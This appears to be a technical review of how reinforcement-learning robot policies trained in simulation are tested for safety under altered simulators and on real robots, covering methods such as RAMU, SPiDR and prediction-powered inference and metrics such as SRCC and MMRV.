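A developer can study some effects of a simulator's errors without a robot by training a policy in one simulator, freezing it and running it in a second simulator that differs in a known way. The second simulator stands in for the real world, but the developer knows exactly what changed and can count every violation.

### A longer run

The simplest change is to let the policy run for longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) did this with a simulated cart-pole, a cart that moves along a line with a pole hinged on top. The cart had to travel to the right at a target speed while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. Bastani trained a small neural network on 200-step runs, and it had a perfect safety record at that length. When Bastani ran the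 same network for 1,000 steps, it still earned a good reward, which depended on the distance travelled, but its safety probability fell to "essentially zero". A version with a run-time shield stayed safe in both tests.

The physics was the same in both. The network was trained on runs that ended at step 200, so its training never penalised a lean that became dangerous after that. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but a slow drift would be enough to explain the result. If the lean starts at 0.01 radians and grows by 1 per cent per step, it is 0.073 radians at step 200 and passes 0.15 soon after step 270.

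The exact figure is hard to interpret. Bastani defines safety probability as the share of visited states that are safe, but the first 200 steps of a long run should be as safe as a short run, which would make that share at least 20 per cent. A figure near zero makes more sense as the share of runs that stayed safe to the end.

The network also had no cost limit in training, so the experiment doesn't show that a constrained policy would fail in the same way. But navigation benchmarks have the same gap, because they return the robot to a safe starting position after every 1,000 steps. At 20 decisions per second, that is a reset every 50 seconds, which a deployed delivery robot won't get. A developer can easily check for this problem by running the frozen policy in much longer episodes.

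### A different body

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed the robot instead. They used five simulated tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, which were swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with both a two-legged and a four-legged robot. A step counted as unsafe if the cart left its permitted range, the two-legged robot's joints moved too fast or the four-legged robot's joints bent too far. The safety limit allowed 100 unsafe steps per 1,000, so the experiment did not test near-zero violations.

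They trained each policy for a million steps, then tested it with one physical property altered:

| Robot | Altered property | Value in training | Range in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Two-legged walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Four-legged robot | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

The baseline was CRPO, a standard safe reinforcement learning method that alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. Its policies stayed within the cost budget in only 51 per cent of the tests.

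About half is expected if policies finish training right at the limit and a change in one direction raises the cost while a change in the other lowers it. Queeney and Benosman also made the constraints deliberately hard. For each task, they considered four definitions of an unsafe step and generally picked the strictest one that didn't reduce the baseline's reward. A policy with near-zero cost would start further from the limit of 100 unsafe steps, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would stay within a much lower limit.

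### Preparing for unknown changes

The same paper introduces a method called RAMU, short for risk-averse model uncertainty. It takes each move the robot makes in the training simulator and calculates what would follow if the move had been somewhat larger or smaller. If s is the state before the move and s′ the state after it, the altered next state is

$$\tilde{s}' = s + (1 + x)(s' - s)$$

where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each coordinate of the state. RAMU draws five alternatives, and a critic estimates the future cost of each. A plain average would give each estimate a weight of 20 per cent. RAMU ranks them from worst to best and uses the Wang transform, a formula from insurance mathematics, to give them weights of about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 per cent. If the estimates are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the agent trains on a cost of 6.3 instead of 4. It treats reward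 with the same pessimism. Queeney and Benosman prove that this amounts to preparing for the worst distribution of environments within a certain set, without having to search for that distribution during training.

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random changes with deliberately harmful ones. One neural network learns which changes to a move would most raise the predicted cost, and another learns which would most reduce the predicted reward. A limit keeps the changes to about 2 per cent on average. Optimal transport cost is a family of measures that includes total variation and the Wasserstein distance. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, the worst environment within a given transport cost of the training simulator corresponds to a set of altered moves like these.

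Both methods use the altered moves only in the critic's calculations. The robot never makes these moves, so a developer could also use the methods with data from a physical robot. Adversarial training, which both papers use for comparison, is more dangerous because a second agent that tries to cause violations controls the robot for a small share of the training steps.

Queeney and colleagues repeated the earlier test design and compared all the methods. The table gives cost and reward relative to the baseline.

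| Training method | Tests within budget | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe method (CRPO) | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization of a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomization of the tested property | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| RAMU | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Adversary on 5% of steps | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Adversary on 10% of steps | 88% | 0.28 | 0.95 |

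Most of RAMU's improvement came from the altered moves, not the pessimistic weights. With equal weights, it still stayed within the budget in 74 per cent of the tests. Optimal transport perturbations did better than RAMU with much smaller changes, presumably because those changes were the most harmful. Policies trained against the stronger adversary were about as safe but earned less reward, and they committed the most violations during training.

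The two rows for domain randomization show that its success depends heavily on guessing which property will change. In the successful version, the developer varied that property across the middle half of the test range, which for the walker meant torso lengths from 0.20 to 0.40. In the other version, the developer varied the mass of the pole or the friction between the robot's feet and the ground, but the tests changed length or density. This version did hardly better than no randomization.

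RAMU and optimal transport perturbations don't need such a guess, but they can't add new kinds of movement. They stretch or shrink the movements that occur in the training simulator, so a coordinate that doesn't change there stays the same in every altered version. If a delivery robot never slides sideways in the simulator, it never slides sideways in the critic's calculations either, because increasing zero by 20 per cent still gives zero. These methods are therefore well suited to a change like a longer torso, which mostly alters the size of movements that already occur, but they can miss the effects of a wet floor, which can introduce a new kind of movement.

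### Robust policies that are still unsafe

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of changes across 273 configurations: altered gravity, body proportions and motor strength, noise in sensors and actions, delays, and moved goals. In its largest comparison, of 20 algorithms, the methods designed for robustness scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. The scores measure only task success, not cost, on a scale where 0 is roughly the level of a random policy and 100 that of a good one.

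A simulated one-legged hopper also faced several changes at once, namely altered friction, mass and motor strength, occasional shoves, noisy motors and a delay of one or two control steps (8 or 16 milliseconds). The delay alone cut the hopper's score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. The combination was worse than any single change. Tests that alter one property at a time may therefore understate the problems on a real robot, where many things differ from the simulator at once.

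The most informative tests for safety required a humanoid robot to walk and a robot arm to open a drawer. Chen and colleagues compared five methods. Three had no cost constraint: PPO, PPO with domain randomization, and PPO trained against an adversary that corrupts its observations. The other two were versions of RAMU and SPiDR, the method from As and colleagues that penalises states where simulators disagree.

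The drawer tests used 14 conditions outside the ranges the randomised methods had trained on. For example, training included delays of up to two steps, while the tests used three or four. A trial succeeded if the arm opened the drawer by more than 30 centimetres, and it was safe if the total cost, which measured violations of the arm's joint limits, stayed below 20. PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6 per cent of trials, but none of the PPO trials were safe, compared with 84 per cent for SPiDR.

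Successful transfer is weak evidence of safe transfer. The policy worked on every altered drawer but broke the safety limit every time. In the walking task, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the trials with delayed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, and SPiDR in particular, did well on performance and safety in both tasks.

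The comparison is less useful for judging constrained policies. PPO with domain randomization was not trained to respect the joint limits, so its failure doesn't show that the altered conditions caused violations. Testing this would require a constrained version of PPO trained without any robust method, which was not among the five. The experiment also can't separate the effects of SPiDR's penalty and its cost constraint. Even SPiDR exceeded the budget in 16 per cent of trials when conditions were a fairly modest distance outside its training range, although its constraint applies only to the average cost.

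### Faulty sensors and new layouts

Sensor errors can also make a policy fail, even when the robot and floor behave exactly as in training. Suppose a robot passes each hazard with 5 centimetres to spare, and its distance sensor starts to read 10 centimetres too far. The robot now cuts 5 centimetres into every hazard while its readings still show a 5-centimetre gap. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu et al., 2022) studies this kind of error in safe reinforcement learning.

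Chen and colleagues tested the hopper with random sensor noise and with deliberate attacks, in which a program searches for the small change in the readings that most alters the policy's action. ATLA-SA performed best under altered observations among the methods that learn by interacting with the simulator. It trains the policy against a network that corrupts the observations, penalises the policy for acting differently in nearly identical situations, and gives it a memory of the last 100 steps. It also performed best under altered actions, although it was designed only for altered observations. Some of its lead may come from longer training, since it trained for about 5 million steps and ordinary PPO for 2 million.

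Policies that rely on cameras can also do worse when the images change. In another test, a large model that controls two robot arms had to insert a battery into a computer mouse, and the score depended on how closely the arms followed a recorded human demonstration. At the strongest setting, the model kept 95 per cent of its normal score under altered gravity but only 33 per cent with blurred images. The blur changed the images by 13 per cent, while a change in brightness altered them seven times as much and did almost no harm, so the size of a visual change is a poor guide to how much it lowers the score. This matters for agents such as SafeDreamer, whose best-known result depends on camera images.

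These observation tests measured only performance. Chen and colleagues tested SPiDR and RAMU by altering physical properties and delays but not sensor readings, so their results don't show whether either method would keep the cost down with a noisy sensor or a dirty lens.

Bastani names new obstacle layouts as a likely cause of safety failures, but the experiment changed only the length of the run. In their closest test, Chen and colleagues moved the goal of a pushing task by 25 centimetres, which reduced the score by about a quarter, but they did not move the hazards.

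Safety-Gymnasium's random layouts cover part of this problem, but it draws the training and test layouts from the same distribution. The robot in the importance-sampling example fails only at narrow gaps. Its failure rate is 0.1 per cent in the simulator but 10 per cent on a delivery route that always goes through a narrow doorway, even though the simulator models narrow gaps perfectly. A developer could test for this by freezing a PointGoal1 policy and moving the hazards closer together, with everything else unchanged.

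### Policies that identify their environment

The robust methods above train one policy to cope with every environment, which works less well when different environments require different actions. Suppose a robot is moving at full speed a metre from a hazard. On a dry floor it can safely continue, but on a wet floor it must brake now. If it can't tell the floors apart, it has to brake on both or sometimes slide into the hazard. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* proves a similar result for reward. If two environments favour different actions, and the wrong action is worse by at least δ in each, any policy that can't distinguish them loses at least δ/2 in one of the two, and more data doesn't remove this loss.

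The paper's solution is to give the policy an estimate of the environment's hidden properties, as mentioned earlier. A second network, the encoder, infers them from the robot's recent experience. Training takes place in many randomised simulators:

1. The encoder receives a set of recorded moves, each with its starting state, action, next state, reward and cost.
2. For each move, it produces an estimate of the hidden properties and a measure of uncertainty.
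3. It combines these into the single estimate that the policy receives.
4. Critics learn the whole distribution of future reward and cost, not just the averages.

The fourth step lets the developer adjust how much risk the policy accepts after training. While the estimate of the environment is poor, the robot acts cautiously by giving more weight to bad outcomes. As the estimate improves, it accepts more risk in return for better performance. RAMU, by contrast, sets its level of pessimism during training and keeps it fixed.

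This makes sense if the real environment resembles one of the simulators. If it doesn't, the encoder may produce a wrong estimate with low uncertainty, because it combines its estimates by multiplying normal distributions, which can only reduce the uncertainty. If each move gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 moves, whether or not any of the simulators resembles the real environment. If the risk setting depends on this standard deviation, the robot takes more risks on a floor that it has misidentified.

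The method also assumes that the real environment stays the same. If a dry floor becomes wet after the robot has recorded 1,000 moves, the first few slips will barely change the estimate unless the developer discards old data. An experiment that changes the floor halfway through an episode would show how quickly such a policy becomes cautious again.

### What an altered simulator can establish

All these experiments can identify causes. When the same frozen network is safe for 200 steps and unsafe over 1,000, the length of the run must be responsible. Researchers can also repeat a simulated run thousands of times while changing only one thing. When a real robot hits something, the cause could be the floor, the battery, the camera or the software, and the sensors may not record the collision.

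The percentages depend on which changes the experimenter chose. Suppose a walker stays within its budget for torso lengths from 0.20 to 0.35. Tests spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.50 give a pass rate of 37.5 per cent, while tests spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.40 give 75 per cent. Neither figure is the probability that a real robot will be safe, because a real robot's torso has one length, which its developer can measure.

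The experimenter's choice of which properties to change can also favour a method. SPiDR's drawer tests extended the same list of properties it had trained on. Domain randomization passed 76 per cent of the tests when it had trained on the property that changed, and 55 per cent when it had trained on the wrong one. The second case is closer to the situation of a developer who hasn't foreseen how the real world will differ from the simulator.

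Measurements from the real machine can make the choice less arbitrary. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used hardware logs to measure the delay (83 milliseconds) and the error in the arms' movements (0.020 radians). Both matched the second mildest of their four test levels, so the tests also covered conditions worse than those on the real arms. The developer of a delivery robot could likewise measure braking distance, motor delay and sensor error, then test the frozen policy at and beyond the measured values, first separately and then together. If violations rise sharply within the measured range, the policy isn't ready for that robot. If they stay near zero, the developer can rule out those differences as a cause of violations, but not conditions missing from the simulator, such as a wet floor.

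## Whether simulated navigation scores predict real ones

Tests in a second simulator show how a policy copes with changes its developer thought of, but not how closely either simulator resembles a real building. To find that out, researchers copy a real room into a simulator, run the same frozen policies in both, and compare the scores. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) established this method for navigation.

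### One room and nine models

The team placed cardboard boxes in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. A small wheeled robot had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. The nine models had been trained by reinforcement learning in other simulated buildings. They differed in their sensors (colour images, depth images, or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings used for training. Each model drove five routes three times in each layout, which gave 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

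To compare the scores, Kadian and colleagues defined the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation across models:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})^2}}$$

Here s_i is the average score of model i in the simulator, r_i is its average score on the robot, and the bars denote averages over all models. A value of 1 means the points (s_i, r_i) lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means models with better simulated scores do not tend to have better real ones.

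They calculated it for the success rate and for SPL, a score that also rewards short routes. SPL is 0 for a failed run and, for a successful one, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The first row of the table uses the simulator settings of a 2019 navigation competition, and the second uses the settings that gave the highest correlation.

| Simulator settings | SRCC, success | SRCC, SPL | Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL |
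|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Tuned | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

Most of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line cut through the wall. Some models had learned to exploit these errors during training. Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The combination that best predicted real scores had no sliding and no movement error, which suggests that their model of movement error was inaccurate.

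The tuned figures probably overstate slightly how well the simulator predicts real performance. The team chose the best of 22 combinations using the same real runs on which they reported the result, and did not test the choice on new runs. The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only nine models. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18. The sliding explanation is more convincing than the coefficients alone because it identifies a physical difference between the simulator and the robot.

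None of these scores measures safety. The team let the robot collide up to 40 times in a run before stopping it, so a run with dozens of collisions could still count as a success.

### Later comparisons

Better reconstructions have since produced higher correlations. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a mobile device to capture the places where the robot would work, and trained navigation policies in reconstructions of those places. *EmbodiedSplat* reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between simulated and real scores for these scenes.

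How well simulated scores predict real ones depends heavily on the quality of the reconstruction. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5 per cent of the triangles in their scanned room, the correlation fell by 23 per cent. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares two reconstructions of the same two-armed robot's workspace, using two policies on five tasks, with 20 simulated runs of each policy on each task. The correlation with the real scores was 0.90 when the team matched the objects' sizes and set their physical properties individually. It was 0.51 with a standard recipe that generated each object from a single image and used the physics engine's default properties. A developer therefore can't assume that a high correlation found with one reconstruction of one place will hold for a different simulator, such as Safety-Gymnasium.

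Much of the recent work concerns robot arms. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns a video of a table top into a simulated scene. They tested five large pretrained models on four fairly easy tasks, such as putting a cup in a bowl. They also tested three of the models on three harder tasks, after further training on 50 real demonstrations per task. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.911 over the seven tasks. The real success rates are all multiples of 4 per cent, which is consistent with 25 trials each, the number the paper gives for a related experiment.

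These correlations are based on very few policies. With only three, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 14 per cent of the time. The similar results across seven tasks make chance a less likely explanation.

SimFoundry also uses a second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), as does *PolaRiS* (2025), an earlier system of the same kind. It looks for pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order and weights each mistake by how much the real scores differ:

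$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |r_i-r_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(r_i<r_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if policy i scores lower than policy j in simulation or on the robot but not both, and 0 otherwise. In a fruit-serving task, one model succeeded in 4 per cent of real trials and 20 per cent of simulated ones, while another succeeded in 8 and 12 per cent. The simulator ranked them in the wrong order, but the real difference was only 4 percentage points. This error counts once for each of the two models, and the other three models had no ranking errors, so the MMRV is (0.04 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.016. The average over all seven tasks was 0.018, close to the ideal of zero.

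Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in PolaRiS, where the average correlation was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS does better if developers first give the policies some training on its simulated images, but this comparison did not allow that training.

### Right order, wrong rates

Correlation and MMRV are useful for choosing between policies. A developer who has to decide whether any of them is safe enough needs the actual rate of violations, and neither measure tests whether the simulator gets that right. Suppose three policies for a delivery robot have these collision rates per trip:

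| Policy | Simulated collision rate | Real collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 0.2% | 2% |
| C | 0.4% | 4% |

The correlation is exactly 1 because the points lie on a straight line, and the MMRV is 0 because the simulator ranks the policies correctly. But if the developer accepts at most one collision in 200 trips, all three policies pass in the simulator and fail in reality. At 50 trips a day, the simulator predicts that policy A will collide once every 20 days, while the real robot collides once every two days. Multiplying every simulated rate by ten, or adding 5 percentage points to each, would leave the correlation unchanged.

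SimFoundry's own results contain a gap of this kind, though for success instead of collisions. Averaging its published success rates over tasks and policies gives the following:

| Tasks | Average correlation | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easier tasks | 0.92 | 49% | 47% |
| Three harder tasks | 0.90 | 50% | 14% |

The simulator's success rates were almost exactly right on average for the easier tasks and far off for the harder ones, yet the correlations are nearly the same. When the task was to put a marker in a drawer, the three models succeeded in 48, 60 and 32 per cent of real trials but only 4, 20 and 0 per cent of simulated ones, with an MMRV of zero. *DREAM* (2026) reports the same pattern on two other tasks. Its simulator ranked three policies perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but most of its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points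 too low.

These simulators underestimated real performance, but the direction of the error depends on the simulator's details. For Kadian and colleagues' nine models, the average SPL was 0.67 in the simulator with sliding, 0.57 on the robot and 0.52 in the tuned simulator, so changing the settings turned an overestimate into an underestimate. In *GASE* (2026), a navigation model succeeded less often in simulation than on the robot because the simulated collisions were stricter. A developer can't tell from the correlation whether their simulator overestimates or underestimates real performance.

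Whether simulation overstates or understates real performance can also depend on where the policy trained. In the drawer task, Ranawaka and colleagues trained one of their models in two ways. The version trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 20 per cent of simulated trials and 60 per cent of real ones, while the version trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 60 per cent of simulated trials and 20 per cent of real ones. A developer who chose between them by simulator score would have picked the one that did worse on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.31 across six versions (two models, each trained on simulated data, real data or both), compared with 0.915 across the three models trained on real data. In another task, a policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 97 per cent of simulated trials and in none of the real ones.

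The main correlation in SimFoundry comes from policies that had no opportunity to learn the simulator's peculiarities. Agents such as SafeDreamer train entirely in a simulator, so they do have that opportunity. Kadian and colleagues' study is more relevant to them in this respect, because all nine of its models trained in simulation.

### Success rates and real collisions

*EA-Nav* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports collision counts from real robots. Its navigation model learns by imitating recorded movement instead of by reinforcement learning. The model takes the robot's dimensions as input, estimates how close its planned path comes to obstacles and steers the path away if the gap is too small. The team tested it against four other methods in three simulated scenes, then on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one with a goal 4 metres ahead.

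The table shows success in the least cluttered simulated scene and the results for the four-legged robot at its normal size. Each real-world figure comes from five trials.

| Method | Simulated success | Real success | Real collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavDP | 73% | 60% | 60% |
| EA-Nav | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| iPlanner | 66% | 20% | 100% |
| ExAug | 61% | 20% | 20% |
| NoMaD | 55% | 20% | 20% |

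Simulated success predicted real collisions poorly here. NavDP had the highest simulated success but collided in three of its five real trials, and iPlanner beat ExAug and NoMaD in simulation but collided in every real trial. *EA-Nav* attributes the collisions to methods that head aggressively for a goal given as a position. ExAug and NoMaD use an image of the goal instead, which made them safer but more likely to lose track of the goal.

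A robot can also succeed and collide in the same run. NavDP succeeded in three of five trials and collided in three, so at least one trial had both. A head-on collision with a cardboard box counted as a failure, but the robot was allowed to touch a movable road barrier.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the simulated scenes were not copies of the real course and the paper gives no simulated collision rates. There were also very few trials. EA-Nav had no collisions in five trials with the four-legged robot configured to its largest size, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. To learn whether simulated collisions predict real ones, researchers would need to repeat Kadian and colleagues' design with matched simulated and real rooms, record every contact in both and run many more trials.

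### When every policy scores zero

Near-zero cost is also a problem because a correlation needs scores that vary between policies. If every policy has a simulated cost of zero, the top and bottom of the SRCC formula are both zero and the coefficient is undefined. The same problem arose in one PolaRiS test, where all three policies failed every simulated trial of a task, although their real success rates ranged from 0 to 48 per cent.

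Scores that are almost equal cause nearly the same problem as equal ones. With the competition settings, all but one of Kadian and colleagues' models had simulated success rates close to 100 per cent, but their real success rates varied widely, which is why the correlation was 0.18. Policies with near-perfect safety scores in simulation could differ just as much in real safety.

MMRV is still defined in this case but can be misleading. Suppose policies A, B and C all have a collision rate of zero in the simulator, while their real rates are 1, 2 and 4 per cent. A tie in the simulator counts against the policy with the lower real rate, so the largest violations are 3 percentage points for A, 2 for B and none for C. The MMRV is their mean, 0.017, which is about as good as SimFoundry's average, although the simulator provides no information about which policy is safest. For rare events MMRV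 is always small, because the real rates can't differ by much.

A researcher could restore the variation by adding worse policies, such as checkpoints from early in training. The correlation would then mostly reflect the difference between bad and good policies, and could be very high even if the simulator couldn't distinguish a policy that collides once in 100 trips from one that collides once in 10,000.

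### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

A developer can estimate the real rate directly by measuring the simulator's error on a small number of matched trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form it works as follows:

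1. The tester draws n cases at random from the situations the robot will face, runs the policy on the real robot in each and repeats the case in the simulator.
2. The tester draws N further cases, usually many more, and runs them only in the simulator.
3. The average difference between real and simulated scores in the matched cases estimates the simulator's error.
4. Adding this difference to the average of the simulation-only runs gives an estimate of the real score:

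$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose a robot collides in 1 per cent of 10,000 simulated trips. In 100 matched trips, run both in simulation and in the real world, the simulated robot collides once and the real robot ten times. The real collision rate in the matched trips is 9 percentage points higher than the simulated one. Adding this correction to the 1 per cent from the 10,000 simulated trips gives an estimated real collision rate of 10 per cent.

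To get a confidence interval, the tester calculates one interval for the simulated average and another for the correction, then adds their lower ends and their upper ends. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same method to robot arms, assigns about 90 per cent of the permitted chance of error to the correction because it is estimated from few trials. Badithela and colleagues found that calculating a single interval from all the data was more efficient. Both methods give a valid interval however poor the simulator is, provided that scores have known limits and all the cases come from the same distribution.

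Adding simulated trials modestly reduces the number of real trials needed. In the first experiment, a robot arm had to pick up unfamiliar objects. With 60 real objects, each tried from five positions, the 90 per cent confidence interval had an average width of 0.187. Adding another 700 objects in simulation narrowed it to 0.160. Reaching that precision without simulation would have required more real trials, and simulation removed the need for over a quarter of them.

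Further simulation hardly helps beyond that point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the real trials. The team also had to take its extra simulated objects from a model library, so the two sets of cases came from only roughly the same distribution.

The method saves trials only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores themselves. The simulator must therefore predict results in individual cases, which is a stricter requirement than ranking policies. In a second experiment, with objects in four starting positions, the correlation between matched cases was 0.59 and the method saved over 20 per cent of trials. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulated scores had reflected the difficulty of that position but did not predict the smaller differences among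 the others.

A policy that never collides in simulation is in the same situation, because every f is 0 and the formula reduces to the average of the real trials. Even a million simulated trips then add nothing, and 60 real trips without a collision still allow a true collision rate of up to 4.9 per cent. The developer could replace the simulated collision count with a more sensitive prediction, such as a risk score based on how close the simulated robot came to an obstacle. The correction works for any prediction that has known limits and is fixed in advance, but it reduces the number of real trials needed only if the simulated near misses tend to occur on the trips where the real robot collides.

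## Constrained policies tested on real robots

A few teams have trained policies under a cost constraint in simulation and then measured the same cost on physical robots. In one such test, As and colleagues used a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot to compare plain domain randomization with SPiDR, their method of penalising states where simulators' predictions differ. The policies trained with domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but violated it on both robots, while the SPiDR policies met it on both.

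### How SPiDR changes the cost

SPiDR leaves the learning algorithm as it is and changes only the cost that the simulator records:

1. The program draws a batch of simulators with random physical parameters. For each one, it also draws a group of n further simulators.
2. The policy acts in one simulator, which returns a reward, a cost and the next state.
3. Each simulator in the group predicts the next state from the same starting state and action.
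4. The program measures how much the predictions differ and adds a multiple of the result to the cost.
5. An ordinary constrained algorithm, such as CRPO or a Lagrangian method, trains the policy on the increased cost.

The increased cost is

$$\tilde{c} = c + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{Var}(s'_{1,j},\ldots,s'_{n,j})$$

where c is the original cost, s′_{i,j} is coordinate j of the next state that simulator i predicts, and m is the number of coordinates. Here λ is a fixed penalty weight, not the Lagrange multiplier.

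Suppose the state is just the car's position in metres, and λ is 45, one of the values the team used on the real car. Suppose also that the predicted positions have a standard deviation of 0.02 at low speed and 0.1 at high speed. The penalty then adds 0.018 to the cost of each step at low speed and 0.45 at high speed. Because the penalty is 25 times larger when the spread is five times larger, training strongly discourages the manoeuvres for which the simulators' predictions differ most.

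In tests on three simulated tasks, policies trained with groups of eight or more simulators stayed within the constraint limit, and the extra predictions from groups of up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

### The car and the quadruped

As and colleagues had the car drive to a goal without leaving a rectangular arena or hitting tyres, which served as obstacles. Each step in contact with a tyre incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. A hard crash therefore incurred a higher cost than a light touch, unlike under Safety-Gymnasium's default cost. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, so the recorded cost did not depend on whether the car could detect the tyres.

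The quadruped, a Unitree Go1, had to follow random commands to walk forwards, walk sideways or turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. The legs can hit each other in these positions, which may damage the robot or make it fall. The team chose this constraint because the robot measures its joint angles reliably.

The team trained all policies only in simulation, tested each one in five trials on the car or ten on the quadruped, and published the measured costs as charts. They got the same result when they repeated the quadruped experiment with PPO instead of SAC. Domain randomization met the constraint only in simulation, while SPiDR met it both in simulation and on the robot.

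The safer policies still did their tasks. On the car, domain randomization earned less reward than SPiDR because it often overshot the goal, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly. On the quadruped, both methods lost a similar amount of reward compared with simulation, so reward alone gave no reason to prefer SPiDR.

RAMU, which alters the state transitions used in the critic's calculations, followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8 per cent of trials on the quadruped and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison puts RAMU at a disadvantage, because it was trained in a single simulator with its default settings. Yarden As and colleagues acknowledge that it might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

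### Why domain randomization underestimated the cost

A simulated version of the race-car task points to one cause. The training simulator uses a simplified car model that ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground, while the test simulator includes them. As and colleagues widened the range of throttle settings in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still violated the constraint in the test simulator. This makes sense, since a policy can't learn about skidding from cars that can't skid, even if their throttle settings vary more.

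SPiDR's training simulators also lacked tyre forces, yet its policies met the constraint. Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an effect missing from all of them, so the penalty on disagreement probably protected the car from skidding indirectly, by slowing it down. The simulators' predictions of the car's position differ most at high speed, when tyre forces also matter most. The penalty might not have helped against a problem that also occurs at low speed, such as a patch of oil.

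The race car was one of six tasks in which the team trained policies in one set of simulators and tested them in another. Four were balancing and walking tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, and the sixth was PointGoal2 from Safety Gym. SPiDR met the constraint on all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in a single simulator failed to meet it on any. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four balancing and walking tasks but violated the constraint on the race car.

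The PointGoal2 result is the most relevant to benchmark scores. The team reduced the damping of the robot's movements by up to 40 per cent, increased its mass by up to 5 per cent and varied its motor strength within the range used for domain randomization. These changes pushed the ordinary constrained policies over the limit. A near-zero-cost policy might still have passed, because it would have had more room below the limit. The team ran PointGoal2 only in simulation, so the result is not direct evidence about a physical robot.

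### A limit of zero on the real car

A simpler way to allow for simulator error is to train with a stricter limit than the real car has to meet. As and colleagues tried this on the race car with simulated limits of 7.5 and zero. The real car's cost fell but stayed above its limit.

This is not quite a hardware test of a near-zero-cost driving policy, because with a limit of zero, the Lagrangian algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. SafeDreamer, or an agent trained with AutoCost's safety margin, might reach zero in the same simulator. Running such a policy on the car would show whether near-zero simulated cost is enough for safety on the car.

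As and colleagues also object that a stricter limit applies equally everywhere, so it can make the policy too cautious where the simulator is accurate and not cautious enough where the simulator is wrong. SPiDR's penalty varies with the state and action, so it can discourage a fast turn without discouraging a slow one.

### What five or ten trials can show

A small number of trials can reveal a large difference. If all five SPiDR trials on the car had a lower cost than all five trials with domain randomization, the probability of this happening by luck would be one in 252. Luck is even less likely because the same difference appeared on two machines, and with two algorithms on one of them.

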